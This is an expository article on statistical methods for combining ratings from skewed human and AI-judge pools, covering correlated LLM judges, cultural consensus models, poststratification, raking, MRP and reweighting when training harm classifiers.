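Adding raters doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, study AI models that act as judges. In an example with three judges, a method that assumed independence chose the wrong label with near certainty, even though it had the correct error rates for each judge. They also prove that the error rate of such a method can stay above a fixed level however many judges are added, even if every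 judge is better than chance, because the method treats shared errors as independent evidence. In the same setting, a method that models the correlations can bring the error rate towards zero.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures the loss of information. Seven AI judges, the best from each of seven model families, were together worth only 1.93 independent votes. On one of four datasets, the Dawid–Skene model did worse than a majority vote. A shared upbringing or ideology among human raters would affect the calculation in the same way as shared training data among AI judges.

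One fix, described in Ibrahim and colleagues' 2024 review, is to sort raters into groups by how their answers correlate, estimate one collective answer for each group, and then combine these answers. In a simulation with 80 raters in four groups, this method was more accurate than methods that did not model the groups.

For the website, this would stop the model from treating each rater in A as independent evidence. But it would leave only two collective voters, A and B, and we would have to estimate two unknown accuracies from a single rate of agreement between them. Without further information, we cannot tell from the ratings which group is more reliable.

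The operators could supply that information by labelling some comments themselves. A few known answers can reduce the errors in estimated confusion matrices. This makes sense if the raters' job is to apply the site's written policy, but if their job is to report what members find harmful, the operators' labels would only replace the majority's standard with the operators' own.

### Evidence that quality filters remove dissenters

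Simulations with the subpopulation model NUTMEG had suggested that error models can misclassify good raters in a minority as bad ones. Fleisig and colleagues looked for this problem in data from real raters. Of the 22 datasets they considered, only two kept the answers of known spammers, which the test required. In DICES-350, 123 raters judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and the dataset's creators had marked 19 of the raters as spammers. In the other dataset, 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 questions about their work, and 40 of the workers were marked as spammers.

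The team ranked raters by MACE's competence score, by average agreement with other raters, and by the CrowdTruth framework's quality score. It then removed the lowest-ranked raters step by step. The methods worked best when they removed only the lowest 2 to 4%. Removing more than about 5% moved the average ratings further from those of the genuine raters, whichever method was used. On the Mechanical Turk survey, no method classified raters more accurately than a rule that treated everyone as genuine. Spammers made up 15% and 19% of the two pools, so an analyst who tried to remove them all would have removed far more than 5% of raters.

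The filters failed partly because they rely on the assumption that spammers answer erratically. Most real spammers had answer patterns like everyone else's, and those who stood out were unusually repetitive. Someone who always gives the most common answer agrees with many other raters and so looks reliable.

The website could have the same problem. If 80% of its comments have the majority label "not harmful", a rater who always clicks "not harmful" has an apparent accuracy of 80% and a weight of 1.39, compared with 0.85 for an attentive B rater. With a full confusion matrix, this particular rater would have no influence, because an answer that is equally likely under both true labels does not change the odds.

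The experiment tested removing raters, whereas MACE normally keeps every rater and adjusts the weights, and it did not include the original Dawid–Skene model. It therefore does not show that error models in general silence minorities. The spam marks were themselves judgments by the datasets' creators. Still, the results agree with the arithmetic above. Fleisig and colleagues recommend also using evidence from outside the ratings, such as time spent on each task and test questions with unambiguous answers. *ARTICLE* (2024) proposes judging raters by their consistency with themselves instead of with others.

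### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists met the same problem when they interviewed people about an unfamiliar culture, because they knew neither the right answers nor which informants knew the subject well. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) introduced a model that uses the informants' answers to estimate both the right answers and how much each informant knows. This approach is now called cultural consensus theory.

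In the version for true-or-false questions, an informant knows the answer with probability $D$, called competence, and otherwise guesses. The chance of answering correctly is $p=D+(1-D)/2$, so $D=2p-1$. The agreement between two informants, measured as above, is the product of their competences. The same equation identifies the one-accuracy version of the Dawid–Skene model. In familiar domains, Romney and colleagues got good results from as few as four informants.

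In Dawid and Skene's model the hidden answer is a fact about a patient, whereas in cultural consensus theory it is whatever the culture holds to be correct, such as which plants are good for a fever, whether or not the plants work. An informant with a low competence score doesn't share the culture's common knowledge, but may still be right about the world.

This interpretation better suits a question about a community's beliefs, but the 1986 model still assumes a single culture. If A and B hold different beliefs about harm, the model would treat B raters as poorly informed members of A's culture.

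### Several truths at once

Anders and colleagues later allowed for several answer keys. In their model for ratings on a continuous scale, each rater $j$ belongs to one culture $v_j$, and each culture has its own consensus value $T_{v,i}$ for item $i$. The rater forms a private judgment

$$Y_{ij}=T_{v_j,\,i}+\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where the error $\varepsilon_{ij}$ has a standard deviation equal to the item's difficulty divided by the rater's competence. The rater then turns this judgment into an answer, $a_jY_{ij}+b_j$ (on a transformed scale). The number $a_j$ describes a habit of using the ends or the middle of the scale, and $b_j$ a habit of rating high or low. Two people can therefore give different scores and still share a belief.

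This model has to learn every item separately. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) extends it with "infinite deep latent construct cultural consensus theory" (iDLC-CCT). A pretrained neural network represents each item as a list of numbers, $\phi_i$. Each culture has a set of weights $\omega_v$, and its consensus on an item is $T_{v,i}=\phi_i\cdot\omega_v$. Similar items therefore get similar consensus values, and the model can estimate a culture's view of an item that nobody has rated. "Infinite" refers to the model's Dirichlet process, a statistical prior that lets the data determine the number of cultures.

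Gürkan and Suchow tested the model on 40 sets of judgments about jokes, leaders, risks, the healthiness of food and first impressions of faces. For each set, they fitted the model to about 80% of the items and tested its predictions on the rest. iDLC-CCT explained 41% of the variation, compared with 33% for a version that allowed only one culture. The typical prediction error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.20 instead of 0.22. The model found an average of 4.8 cultures per set, and a single culture was not the best fit for any set. In 23 sets, one culture contained at least half of the raters.

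The evidence is narrower than the count of 40 suggests, because 33 of the sets are ratings of different traits in the same collection of computer-generated faces. The number of cultures is also an unreliable measure of real disagreement, because a culture counts even if it has only one member. Judgments of a face's age produced two cultures, but nearly everyone belonged to one of them. Judgments of hair colour produced five, though people are unlikely to hold five different belief systems about hair colour.

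The result also depends on modelling choices. When the researchers assumed everyone had the same tendency to use the ends or middle of the scale, the several cultures in the leadership data merged into one, and the variation explained fell only from 35% to 31%. The gain in prediction shows that raters differ systematically, but not that each cluster is a community with its own values.

*Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2024) applied a simpler version to a survey in which 2,105 US adults answered 62 questions about artificial intelligence in September 2021. The model divided them into four cultures of 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. One culture was consistently more positive than the others, and another was consistently more negative.

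### Which truth to use

A model with several truths could label the website's comment "not harmful" for A's culture and "harmful" for B's. It would no longer treat the B raters as incompetent. But the site must either leave the comment up or take it down, and the model has no rule for choosing between the two labels.

The operators could follow the largest culture. Culture A is the largest in the rater pool because of how the site recruited, but A and B are equal in size in the target population. In the US survey, the same rule would follow 58% of the respondents and ignore the other 42%. The operators could instead filter the site for each member according to that member's own culture. This would avoid a common decision, but A's members could still read comments that B's members find harmful. The operators could also let the culture that a comment targets decide, because its members bear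 the harm. Each option depends on a judgment about fairness that can't be derived from the ratings.

Combining the keys in proportion to the population is also difficult in practice. In the leadership data, age, gender and other demographic traits did not clearly explain which culture a person belonged to. A census has figures for such traits but not for cultures that a model has inferred from ratings. To learn how common each culture is, the operators would need a representative sample of their members, or a way to adjust an unrepresentative sample to match the membership.

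## Weighting ratings to match a target population

Survey researchers have standard ways to adjust samples that don't match the population. The basic one, poststratification, averages the judgments within each group and then combines those averages, weighting each by the group's share of the target population. It doesn't assume that an item has one correct answer, so it suits the website's question about what members find harmful. The analyst needs to know each rater's group and each group's share of the target population.

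### The weight of a rating

The analyst can get the same result by giving every rating from group $g$ the weight

$$w_g=\frac{P_g}{S_g},$$

where $P_g$ is the group's share of the target population and $S_g$ is its share of the rater pool. For the website, group A's weight is 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 and group B's is 0.50/0.20 = 2.5, so one B rater counts as much as four A raters. Two of the eight A raters and both B raters called the comment harmful, which gives a weighted share of

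$$\frac{2(0.625)+2(2.5)}{8(0.625)+2(2.5)}=\frac{6.25}{10}=0.625.$$

The reweighted estimate is 0.625, the average of the two groups' shares, 0.25 and 1.00. It equals A's weight only by coincidence. Replacing the raw share of 0.40 with this estimate changes the verdict from "not harmful" to "harmful".

These weights give group B half of the total only because the comment's ten raters have the same 80:20 mix as the pool. If nine A raters and one B rater had judged the comment, the B rater would have 2.5/8.125, or 31%, of the total weight. The operators could calculate new weights for each comment to restore B's half, but that half would then come from one person's rating. If no B raters had judged the comment, reweighting could not represent the group.

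Poststratification also assumes that the B raters who took part resemble the B members who didn't. If people who volunteer to rate comments are unusually easy to offend, giving B raters a weight of 2.5 amplifies that sensitivity along with the views they share with the rest of their group.

### What weighting costs

A weighted estimate leans on a few people, which makes it less precise. The statistician Leslie Kish proposed a simple measure of the loss in 1965. The effective sample size is the size of the simple random sample that would be about as precise as the weighted data:

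$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}=\frac{10^2}{8(0.625)^2+2(2.5)^2}=\frac{100}{15.625}=6.4.$$

The ten weighted ratings are therefore worth about 6.4 ratings from randomly chosen members. Packages such as balance calculate this figure from a list of weights. It is only a rule of thumb, because the formula doesn't use the answers.

A random sample of 6.4 people with a share of 0.625 would have a standard error of about 0.19. The weighted share is only 0.125 above one half, so the new verdict could easily be due to chance. If one B rater had answered differently, the share would have dropped to 0.375, whereas a different answer from one A rater would have moved it by only 0.06.

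The loss grows quickly with the mismatch. If group B made up 5% of the pool but half of the population, 100 raters would provide only 19 effective ratings. Recruiting more B raters is then often a better use of money than weighting. Six more B raters for the website's comment would bring each group to eight, giving the operators 16 effective ratings without weights.

### Raking, when only separate totals are known

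Real projects usually weight on several traits at once, but official statistics may not cover every combination of them. The operators might know how many members are in group B and how many are under 40, but not how many are both. Raking needs only the separate totals. The analyst adjusts the weights to match the target for the first trait, then each of the others in turn, and repeats the cycle until every trait matches its target (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018, *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Pew Research Center).

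Suppose half of the website's members are under 40. The table follows the total weight of each combination in a pool of 1,000 raters.

| | Raters in the pool | After matching A and B | After matching age | Final total | Weight per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, under 40 | 600 | 375 | 300 | 317 | 0.53 |
| A, 40 or over | 200 | 125 | 167 | 183 | 0.92 |
| B, under 40 | 100 | 250 | 200 | 183 | 1.83 |
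| B, 40 or over | 100 | 250 | 333 | 317 | 3.17 |

After the first step, raters under 40 hold 625 of the 1,000 units of weight, so the analyst multiplies their weights by 0.8 and those of older raters by 1.33. This leaves group A with only 467 units, so the analyst adjusts the groups again, and the corrections shrink with each cycle. Matching the second trait lowers the effective sample size from 640 to about 597.

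Raking fills in the unknown combinations by carrying over the pattern in the pool. The pool's A raters are younger than its B raters, and they are still younger after raking. If both groups of members had the same age mix, each combination should hold 250 units, and raking would not reveal the error. The error does little harm if age shifts everyone's ratings by the same amount, but it can bias the estimate if age affects ratings more in one group than in the other.

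The choice of traits seems to matter more than the choice of weighting method. Mercer and colleagues compared raking with two more elaborate methods, alone and in combination, on more than 30,000 interviews from online panels that people had chosen to join. They checked the results against 24 benchmarks from high-quality federal surveys. No alternative reduced the average error by more than 0.3 percentage points more than raking did. Adding four political traits, including party and ideology, to the usual demographic ones reduced it by a further 1.4 points on average, although most of the bias remained under every method. Weighting on the extra traits also lowered estimated support for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health-care law, from 51% to 46%.

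### Trimming extreme weights

Weighting on many traits can give a few raters very large weights. Analysts often trim these weights by capping them and spreading the excess over the other raters. Trimming usually makes an estimate less variable but more biased. It is worthwhile if it reduces the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias.

There is no single correct cap on the weights. Potter and Zheng, in *Methods and Issues in Trimming Extreme Weights in Sample Surveys*, compared several rules on 1,000 simulated samples of US census tracts. One rule, from a national education survey, caps any weight whose square is more than ten times the average squared weight. Another sets the cap at the median weight plus four or five times the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the weights. Trimming reduced the variance for three of the five quantities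 they estimated, but it tended to make estimates worse when a quantity was strongly correlated with the weights.

The website's ratings have such a correlation, since both of the heavily weighted raters said "harmful". The education survey's rule would not change their weights. The interquartile rule would cut them to 0.625, because eight of the ten weights are identical, which makes the interquartile range zero. That would undo the whole correction. A statistician would reject the second rule for a pool with only two distinct weights, but less extreme caps can also change the verdict. If the excess weight goes to the A raters, a cap of 1.5 gives a weighted share of 0.475, and any cap below about 1.67 turns the verdict back to "not harmful".

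### Multilevel regression and poststratification

Poststratification uses the average of each group's raters as the estimate for the whole group, however few raters there are. Both B raters called the comment harmful, so the estimate for B is 100%. But if the true share were 70%, two randomly chosen B members would both call the comment harmful 49% of the time.

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) estimates the group averages more cautiously. The analyst first fits a regression that predicts a rating from the rater's traits, for example

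$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+a_{\text{age}}+a_{\text{country}}+a_{\text{education}},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the rater says "harmful" and each $a$ is the effect of one category, such as one age band. The regression assumes that the effects of a trait come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation $\sigma$. This assumption pulls the estimates towards the average. A category with thousands of raters hardly moves, while a category with two raters moves a long way. The regression usually estimates $\sigma$ from the ratings, so the pull is weaker for traits whose categories clearly differ.

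The model also produces an estimate for a combination with hardly any raters, based on raters who share some of its traits. Statisticians call this "borrowing strength". The last step is ordinary poststratification with the model's estimates $\hat y_j$ in place of the raw averages:

$$\hat y=\frac{\sum_j N_j\,\hat y_j}{\sum_j N_j},$$

where $N_j$ is the number of people in group $j$ of the target population.

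A simplified version for the website's comment adds $m$ imaginary raters to each group and assumes that 40% of them say "harmful", as in the pooled data. If $h_g$ of a group's $n_g$ real raters said "harmful", the estimate is

$$\hat y_g=\frac{h_g+0.40\,m}{n_g+m}.$$

With two imaginary raters, group A's estimate is 2.8/10 = 0.28 and group B's is 2.8/4 = 0.70. The population has equal numbers of each group, so the combined estimate is the average, 0.49, and the verdict changes back to "not harmful".

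| Imaginary raters per group | Group A | Group B | Combined | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | Harmful |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.53 | Harmful |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.49 | Not harmful |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.42 | Not harmful |

The verdict changes at about 1.7 imaginary raters. The members' opinions are the same in all of these rows, so the change comes from a technical setting.

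The value that the estimates are pulled towards matters as much as how strongly they are pulled. The pooled share of 0.40 mostly reflects group A's opinion, because A has 80% of the raters, so pulling B towards it brings back some of the skew that weighting was supposed to remove. If the two imaginary raters followed the weighted share of 0.625 instead, the estimates would be 0.33 for A and 0.81 for B, giving a combined estimate of 0.57 and a verdict of "harmful" again.

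A full regression would leave the analyst with fewer of these decisions. Fitted to thousands of comments, it could learn how often B raters object to comments of this kind and pull the estimate towards that rate. But the analyst would still choose which traits and interactions to include. Two groups also provide very little evidence about $\sigma$, so the result would depend heavily on what the analyst assumed about it.

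### The Xbox election study

In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, the best-known demonstration of MRP, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues analysed a poll run on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform during the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. The poll collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Respondents were 93% male and 65% were aged 18 to 29, compared with 47% and 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost to Barack Obama.

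The team divided voters by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. Multiplying the numbers of categories gives

$$2\times4\times4\times4\times51\times3\times3\times3=176{,}256$$

groups, or about two respondents per group. Simple averages would have been useless at that size. The team therefore fitted two regressions, one for whether a person supported either major candidate and one for whether a person who did so supported Obama. Both also included Obama's 2008 result in the respondent's state. To weight the groups, the team used 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters, since the usual government survey doesn't record party.

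On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's share of the two-party vote differed from the result by 0.6 percentage points. Across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, the median error was 1.8 points. Even for women aged 65 and over, who must have been rare on a gaming platform, the estimate of Obama's support was 49.5%, close to the 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll.

Wang and colleagues published the analysis after the election, so they knew the result when they presented their model. However, they used only data available before the election for the weighting. The 0.6-point figure is for a single national outcome, but the state and subgroup results make luck an unlikely explanation.

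The traits included party and past vote, which both strongly predict how someone will vote. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (Rothschild, Goel and colleagues, 2014) used the same panel to show how much party matters. It followed 83,283 people who had joined before the first presidential debate. When the results were adjusted for demographic traits alone, Obama's support fell by six points in the four days after the debate, and Romney took the lead. When they were also adjusted for party, Obama's support fell by only two or three points and he led throughout. Democrats had become less willing to answer the poll for about two weeks, and adjusting for age, sex, race, education and state didn't fully correct for this.

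The panel recorded each person's party before their first poll, so switching candidates could not change the trait used for weighting. Rater pools rarely have such a trait. For offensive language, the closest equivalents are beliefs about racism and free speech, which predicted ratings better than race did in Sap and colleagues' experiments. Censuses don't measure these beliefs, so a team would need a separate representative survey to weight on them.

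### MRP with ratings of online posts

The Xbox poll had hundreds of thousands of answers to one question, but rating projects often have only a few answers to each of thousands of questions. In *Fake News Detection via Wisdom of Synthetic & Representative Crowds*, t'Serstevens, Cerina and Piccillo (2024) applied MRP to sparse ratings of this kind. They had 2,030 Americans rate the accuracy of tweets mentioning COVID-19 on a scale from 1 to 4. Each person rated 20 of the 5,513 tweets, so tweets averaged fewer than eight ratings each.

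The researchers compared each tweet's raw average rating with a raked average and an MRP estimate. The raw and raked scores had a correlation of 0.98. Raking changed almost nothing because the researchers applied it to the whole sample, which recruitment quotas had already balanced by age and gender. The few people who rated any one tweet could still be very unrepresentative. MRP instead predicted how each type of person in the population would rate each tweet, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.74 with the raw ones.

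Nobody knows how the whole population would have rated these tweets, so the lower correlation shows that MRP changed the scores but not that it improved them. Part of the change comes from the regression itself, whose predictions for the people who had rated a tweet correlated at 0.93 with the raw scores. Most of the change therefore came from adding predictions for types of people who had not rated the tweet.

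The regression included an interaction between a rater's party and a tweet's topic, which mattered far more than age, gender or state. MRP scores for Democrats and for Republicans had a slightly negative correlation (−0.11). One tweet that complained about crime, inflation and COVID-19 mandates had an average rating of 1.67 among Democrats and 4.00 among Republicans. A representative score for such a tweet depends almost entirely on how many people belong to each party, and few members of either party would agree with that score.

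### Copying ratings with PAIR

Once the developer has weights, they have to reach the model that learns from the ratings. Eckman and colleagues, whose simulation of a skewed pool appeared in the first section, designed Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR) for this purpose. PAIR copies ratings from under-represented groups:

1. Calculate each group's poststratification weight, $P_g/S_g$.
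2. Multiply all the weights by a constant $K$, so that they are close to whole numbers.
3. Round each weight, and include each rating that many times in the training data.

For the website, multiplying the weights of 0.625 and 2.5 by $K=1.6$ gives 1 and 4, so each A rating appears once and each B rating four times. The comment now has 16 ratings, of which 2 + 8 = 10 are "harmful", so the share is 0.625 as before.

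Without the constant, the result depends on the rounding rule. A's weight rounds to 1, but B's weight of 2.5 is halfway between 2 and 3. Rounding up gives a share of 8/14, or 0.57, while some programming languages round halves to the nearest even number, which gives 6/12, a tie. The copies add no information, so the effective sample size is still 6.4, and software that treats the 16 rows as 16 people would overstate the certainty of the result.

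To test PAIR, Eckman and colleagues started with 3,000 real tweets and drew 12 of the 15 existing ratings for each. Let $p_i$ be the share of those 12 raters who called tweet $i$ offensive. They simulated a population split equally between two types of people. Type A calls the tweet offensive with probability $p_i-\beta$ and type B with probability $p_i+\beta$, with both probabilities cut off at 0 and 1. The researchers varied $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.30.

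Deleting three of the six B ratings per tweet from the representative dataset left a skewed set, with weights of 0.75 for A and 1.5 for B. PAIR scaled these to 1 and 2, so each remaining B rating appeared twice. The team trained the language model RoBERTa on each version, with five random starts, and measured its absolute calibration bias on 500 new tweets:

$$\text{ACB}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat p_i-p_i\right|,$$

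where $\hat p_i$ is the model's predicted probability that the tweet is offensive.

For offensive language, PAIR kept the model's calibration bias close to that of a model trained on representative data, and the bias didn't grow with $\beta$ as it did for the model trained on skewed data.

The problem did not show up in the accuracy scores because they measure only whether a prediction falls on the correct side of 0.5. With nine A ratings and three B ratings, the average rating is too low by $\beta/2$, which is 0.15 at the largest $\beta$. A tweet with a true share of 0.30 drops to 0.15, but it is classified as "not offensive" at both values. Only tweets with true shares between 0.50 and 0.65 would switch from "offensive" to "not offensive".

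For hate speech, which made up 16.7% of the ratings, PAIR did not improve calibration. Some of the skewed datasets produced better-calibrated models than the representative one. The simulation's cut-off at zero probably contributed to this. If none of the 12 original raters called a tweet hateful and $\beta$ is 0.2, the cut-off keeps the type A raters' probability of calling it hateful at 0, while type B raters call it hateful 20% of the time. The representative data then have an average of 0.10 and the nine-to-three data have 0.05, but the test compares both with the original share of 0. The skewed data look better because they contain fewer artificial type B ratings.

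Among tweets with original shares between 0.4 and 0.6, where the cut-off has no effect, PAIR appeared to help with hate speech too, so the hate-speech result is weak evidence against copying. The offensive-language test favoured copying, because the simulated raters differed only as a result of group membership. With real raters, copying can correct the ratings only as far as the recorded traits explain them.

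### Copying or weighting the training loss

A developer can also leave the ratings alone and put the weights into the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Each B rating's error then counts 2.5 times and each A rating's 0.625 times. If the model predicts a probability $q$ that the website's comment is harmful, the average loss is

$$-0.625\ln q-0.375\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q=0.625$. Copying gives exactly the same formula. Loss weights need no rounding and no extra rows, so they look like the better choice.

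The two methods can behave differently because training uses small random batches of data. With loss weights, a B rating turns up in one draw out of five and causes a large update to the model, while with copies it turns up in half of the draws and causes a normal-sized update. The average update is the same, but the rare, large ones make training less stable. An, Ying and Zhu (2020) proved this for simple cases in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*. In one of their examples, a model with loss weights started near the best solution and soon jumped to a worse one, while a model trained on resampled data stayed near the best solution.

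They also tested loss weights and resampling on data about a bank's customers, few of whom had accepted an offer. On a measure of ranking accuracy with a maximum of 1, the network scored 0.928 with no correction, 0.931 with loss weights and 0.952 with resampling. The experiment grouped customers by their answer rather than raters by their background, so the size of the gain may not carry over to ratings.

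Loss weights can also lose their effect as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of images classified as dogs no longer followed them. A network that classifies every training example correctly has no errors left to trade off, so weighting some errors more heavily makes little difference. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain this mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same fading in a replication. A penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect, but the strength of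 the correction then depended on the size of the penalty.

Copying ratings may not avoid this problem, because the theory that prompted Byrd and Lipton's experiments applies to extra copies as well as to weights. Disagreement in the training data should protect a rating project. If the website keeps all ten ratings of a comment, no model can match both the "harmful" and the "not harmful" ones, so the weights still affect the best prediction. The PAIR experiment had this structure, with at least nine ratings per tweet.

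The operators could also calculate the weighted share first and train the classifier to predict 0.625 directly, without copies or loss weights. This isn't possible with the many preference datasets that have only one rating per comparison. A large reward model may fit every rating in such a dataset, and how much of the correction remains would then depend partly on how long the model is trained.

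## When weighted ratings are still unrepresentative

Weighting assumes that the raters from each group judge items the way the rest of the group would. The ratings can't confirm this, because the rest of the group didn't rate anything.

### How weighting can make an estimate worse

Both B raters called the website's comment harmful. Suppose that only 60% of all B members would do so, and that the A raters are typical of their group at 25%. The true share is then

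$$0.5\times0.25+0.5\times0.60=0.425.$$

The raw share of 0.40 is 0.025 below the true share of 0.425 and gives the right verdict, "not harmful". The weighted share of 0.625 is 0.20 too high and gives the wrong verdict. The raw share is close only by luck, because the pool has too few B raters and those it has object too often, and these two errors nearly cancel. Weighting corrects for the shortage of B raters, but it makes the second error larger by counting their excess objections more heavily.

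Two randomly chosen B members would both object 36% of the time, so the problem could be due to chance, in which case more raters would fix it. More raters would not help if B members who object easily are also more willing to sign up. The table assumes that the whole pool of 1,000 rates the comment and that the true share stays at 0.425.

| B raters who say "harmful" | Raw share | Weighted share | Closer to 0.425 |
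|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.625 | Raw |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.525 | Raw |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.425 | Weighted |
| 40% | 0.28 | 0.325 | Weighted |

Weighting gives the better estimate as long as the B raters' figure is between 25% and 75%. It therefore still helps despite a fair amount of self-selection, but the operators don't know whether the figure is in that range.

MRP needs the same assumption. It was easier to defend in the Xbox study, which grouped people by party and past vote, among other things, so people within a group had less to disagree about.

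Weighting also treats answers and group labels as accurate. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out that the usual adjustments assume accurate responses. Some people in paid online surveys answer at random to collect the reward, and they disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, possibly because researchers seek out those groups. In a 2022 experiment by Pew Research Center, 12% of respondents under 30 in such a survey said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Giving a large weight to an under-represented group would increase the influence of answers like these on the results.

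### Three surveys and one official count

Researchers can rarely measure how far a weighted estimate is from the truth. COVID-19 vaccination was an exception, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with three online surveys that asked US adults whether they had been vaccinated.

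| | Delphi–Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical number of responses | 250,000 a week | 75,000 a wave | 1,000 a wave |
| Recruitment | Facebook users, through the news feed | Households with a known email address or phone number | Panel drawn from postal addresses |
| Weighted on education and race | No | Yes | Yes |
| Overestimate in mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |

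In almost every wave, the margins of error on the two large surveys were far too narrow to include the official figure. The small survey's margins included it in 10 of 11 waves.

After weighting, people with no education beyond high school made up only 21% of Facebook's sample, compared with 39% of adults, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. Weighting in the Census Bureau's survey raised the same group from 14% of respondents to 39% and brought the racial mix close to the population's. In that survey's March data, 39% of the least educated group and 67% of the most educated were vaccinated, so correcting the education mix alone would have lowered the estimate by about five points. The survey's weighted estimate of vaccination was still more than ten points too high in late May.

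Much of the remaining error probably came from differences within the groups. Bradley and colleagues suspect political party, which neither large survey recorded, and rural residence, which neither used in its weights. To test how much of the small survey's success came from its weights, they reweighted one of its March waves using only age and gender, as Facebook did. It then overestimated vaccination by 2 points, while Facebook's survey was off by 11.

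Recruitment is the most likely reason for that difference, since the Axios–Ipsos panel provided internet access and tablets to members who had none at home. But the survey also worded its question differently, which may have affected the answers. A small sample doesn't guarantee quality, since two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that the team checked also missed the official figure.

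### Splitting the error into three parts

The team explained the errors with a formula from Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*. For an unweighted average,

$$\bar Y_n-\bar Y_N=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\times\sigma,$$

where $\bar Y_n$ is the average in a sample of $n$ people and $\bar Y_N$ is the average in the whole population of $N$.

- The data defect correlation, $\rho$, is the correlation across the whole population between a person's answer and whether the sample includes it. It is positive if vaccinated people are more likely to respond.
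- Data scarcity, the square root, depends on how much of the population is missing from the sample.
- Problem difficulty, $\sigma$, is the standard deviation of the answers in the population. For a yes-or-no question it is largest, at 0.5, when opinion splits evenly.

In a survey of 250,000 respondents from a population of 255 million adults, half of them vaccinated, data scarcity is about 32. A correlation of 0.01 then produces an error of 0.01 × 32 × 0.5 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points. In a random sample of the same population, the correlation would typically be about 0.00006.

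A larger sample doesn't reduce the error if the new respondents come through the same channel and lean the same way. Quadrupling $n$ roughly halves data scarcity in the formula, but the average doesn't move, so the correlation roughly doubles and the error stays at 16 points.

The formula also gives an effective sample size that includes bias:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{N-n}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}.$$

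The effective sample size in this example is about 10. Bradley and colleagues applied the version of the formula for weighted data to the real Facebook survey and calculated an effective sample size below 10 in April 2021, which means a quarter of a million responses were about as informative as a random sample of ten people.

Kish's effective sample size would not have revealed this. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that it does not account for selection bias that remains after weighting. If the website's whole pool rated the comment and every B rater objected, Kish's formula would give 640 effective ratings, but the error of 0.20 is what one would expect from about six randomly chosen members.

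### What carries over to rater pools

Rater pools share the main weakness of the two large surveys, which is that adding more people doesn't remove bias. In Mercer and colleagues' online panel samples, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews cut the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average bias stayed at 6.3 points.

As with the surveys, a rater pool's bias also depends on the question. The large surveys' errors grew between January and May 2021, though people may have been just as willing to answer them. As eligibility widened, vaccination depended more on personal choice, which may be more closely linked than eligibility to whether people answer surveys. Similarly, a rater pool could closely match its target population on medical misinformation but differ greatly from it on slurs.

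When the absolute numbers are wrong, comparisons between them may be wrong too. In March 2021, the large surveys' rankings of the states by vaccination rate agreed only weakly with the official ranking, though they agreed much better by May. A team that uses ratings only to rank comments by harmfulness therefore can't assume the order is right.

The effective sample sizes apply less directly to comment ratings. With ten ratings per comment, chance matters about as much as bias, since the weighted share had a standard error of about 0.19 and the error in the example above was 0.20. Bias matters more over a whole dataset, because chance errors largely cancel when a classifier learns from thousands of comments, but a lean that all the B raters share does not.

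The largest difference is that nobody keeps an official count of what people find harmful. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024), which applies Meng's formula to image collections, stresses that you can't tell how biased a sample is from the sample alone. Developers therefore need some information from outside the rater pool.

### Checks without an official benchmark

The most direct check is to have a small random sample of the target population rate some of the same items. The website's operators can draw such a sample because they have a list of their members. If 100 randomly chosen members rated the comment, the standard error would be about 0.05, small enough to distinguish a true share of 0.425 from the weighted 0.625.

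The operators should make the comparison separately for each group, since errors can cancel in the total. Here the figures would be 25% among both A raters and A members, but 100% among B raters and about 60% among B members. The gap in group B arises because its raters are unlike the group as a whole, not because the weights are wrong.

The classifier needs a similar calibration test. When it gives comments a probability near 0.60, about 60% of the sampled members should find them harmful. This should also hold within subsets, such as comments about group B. Held-out ratings from the original pool can't replace the random sample because they share the pool's bias.

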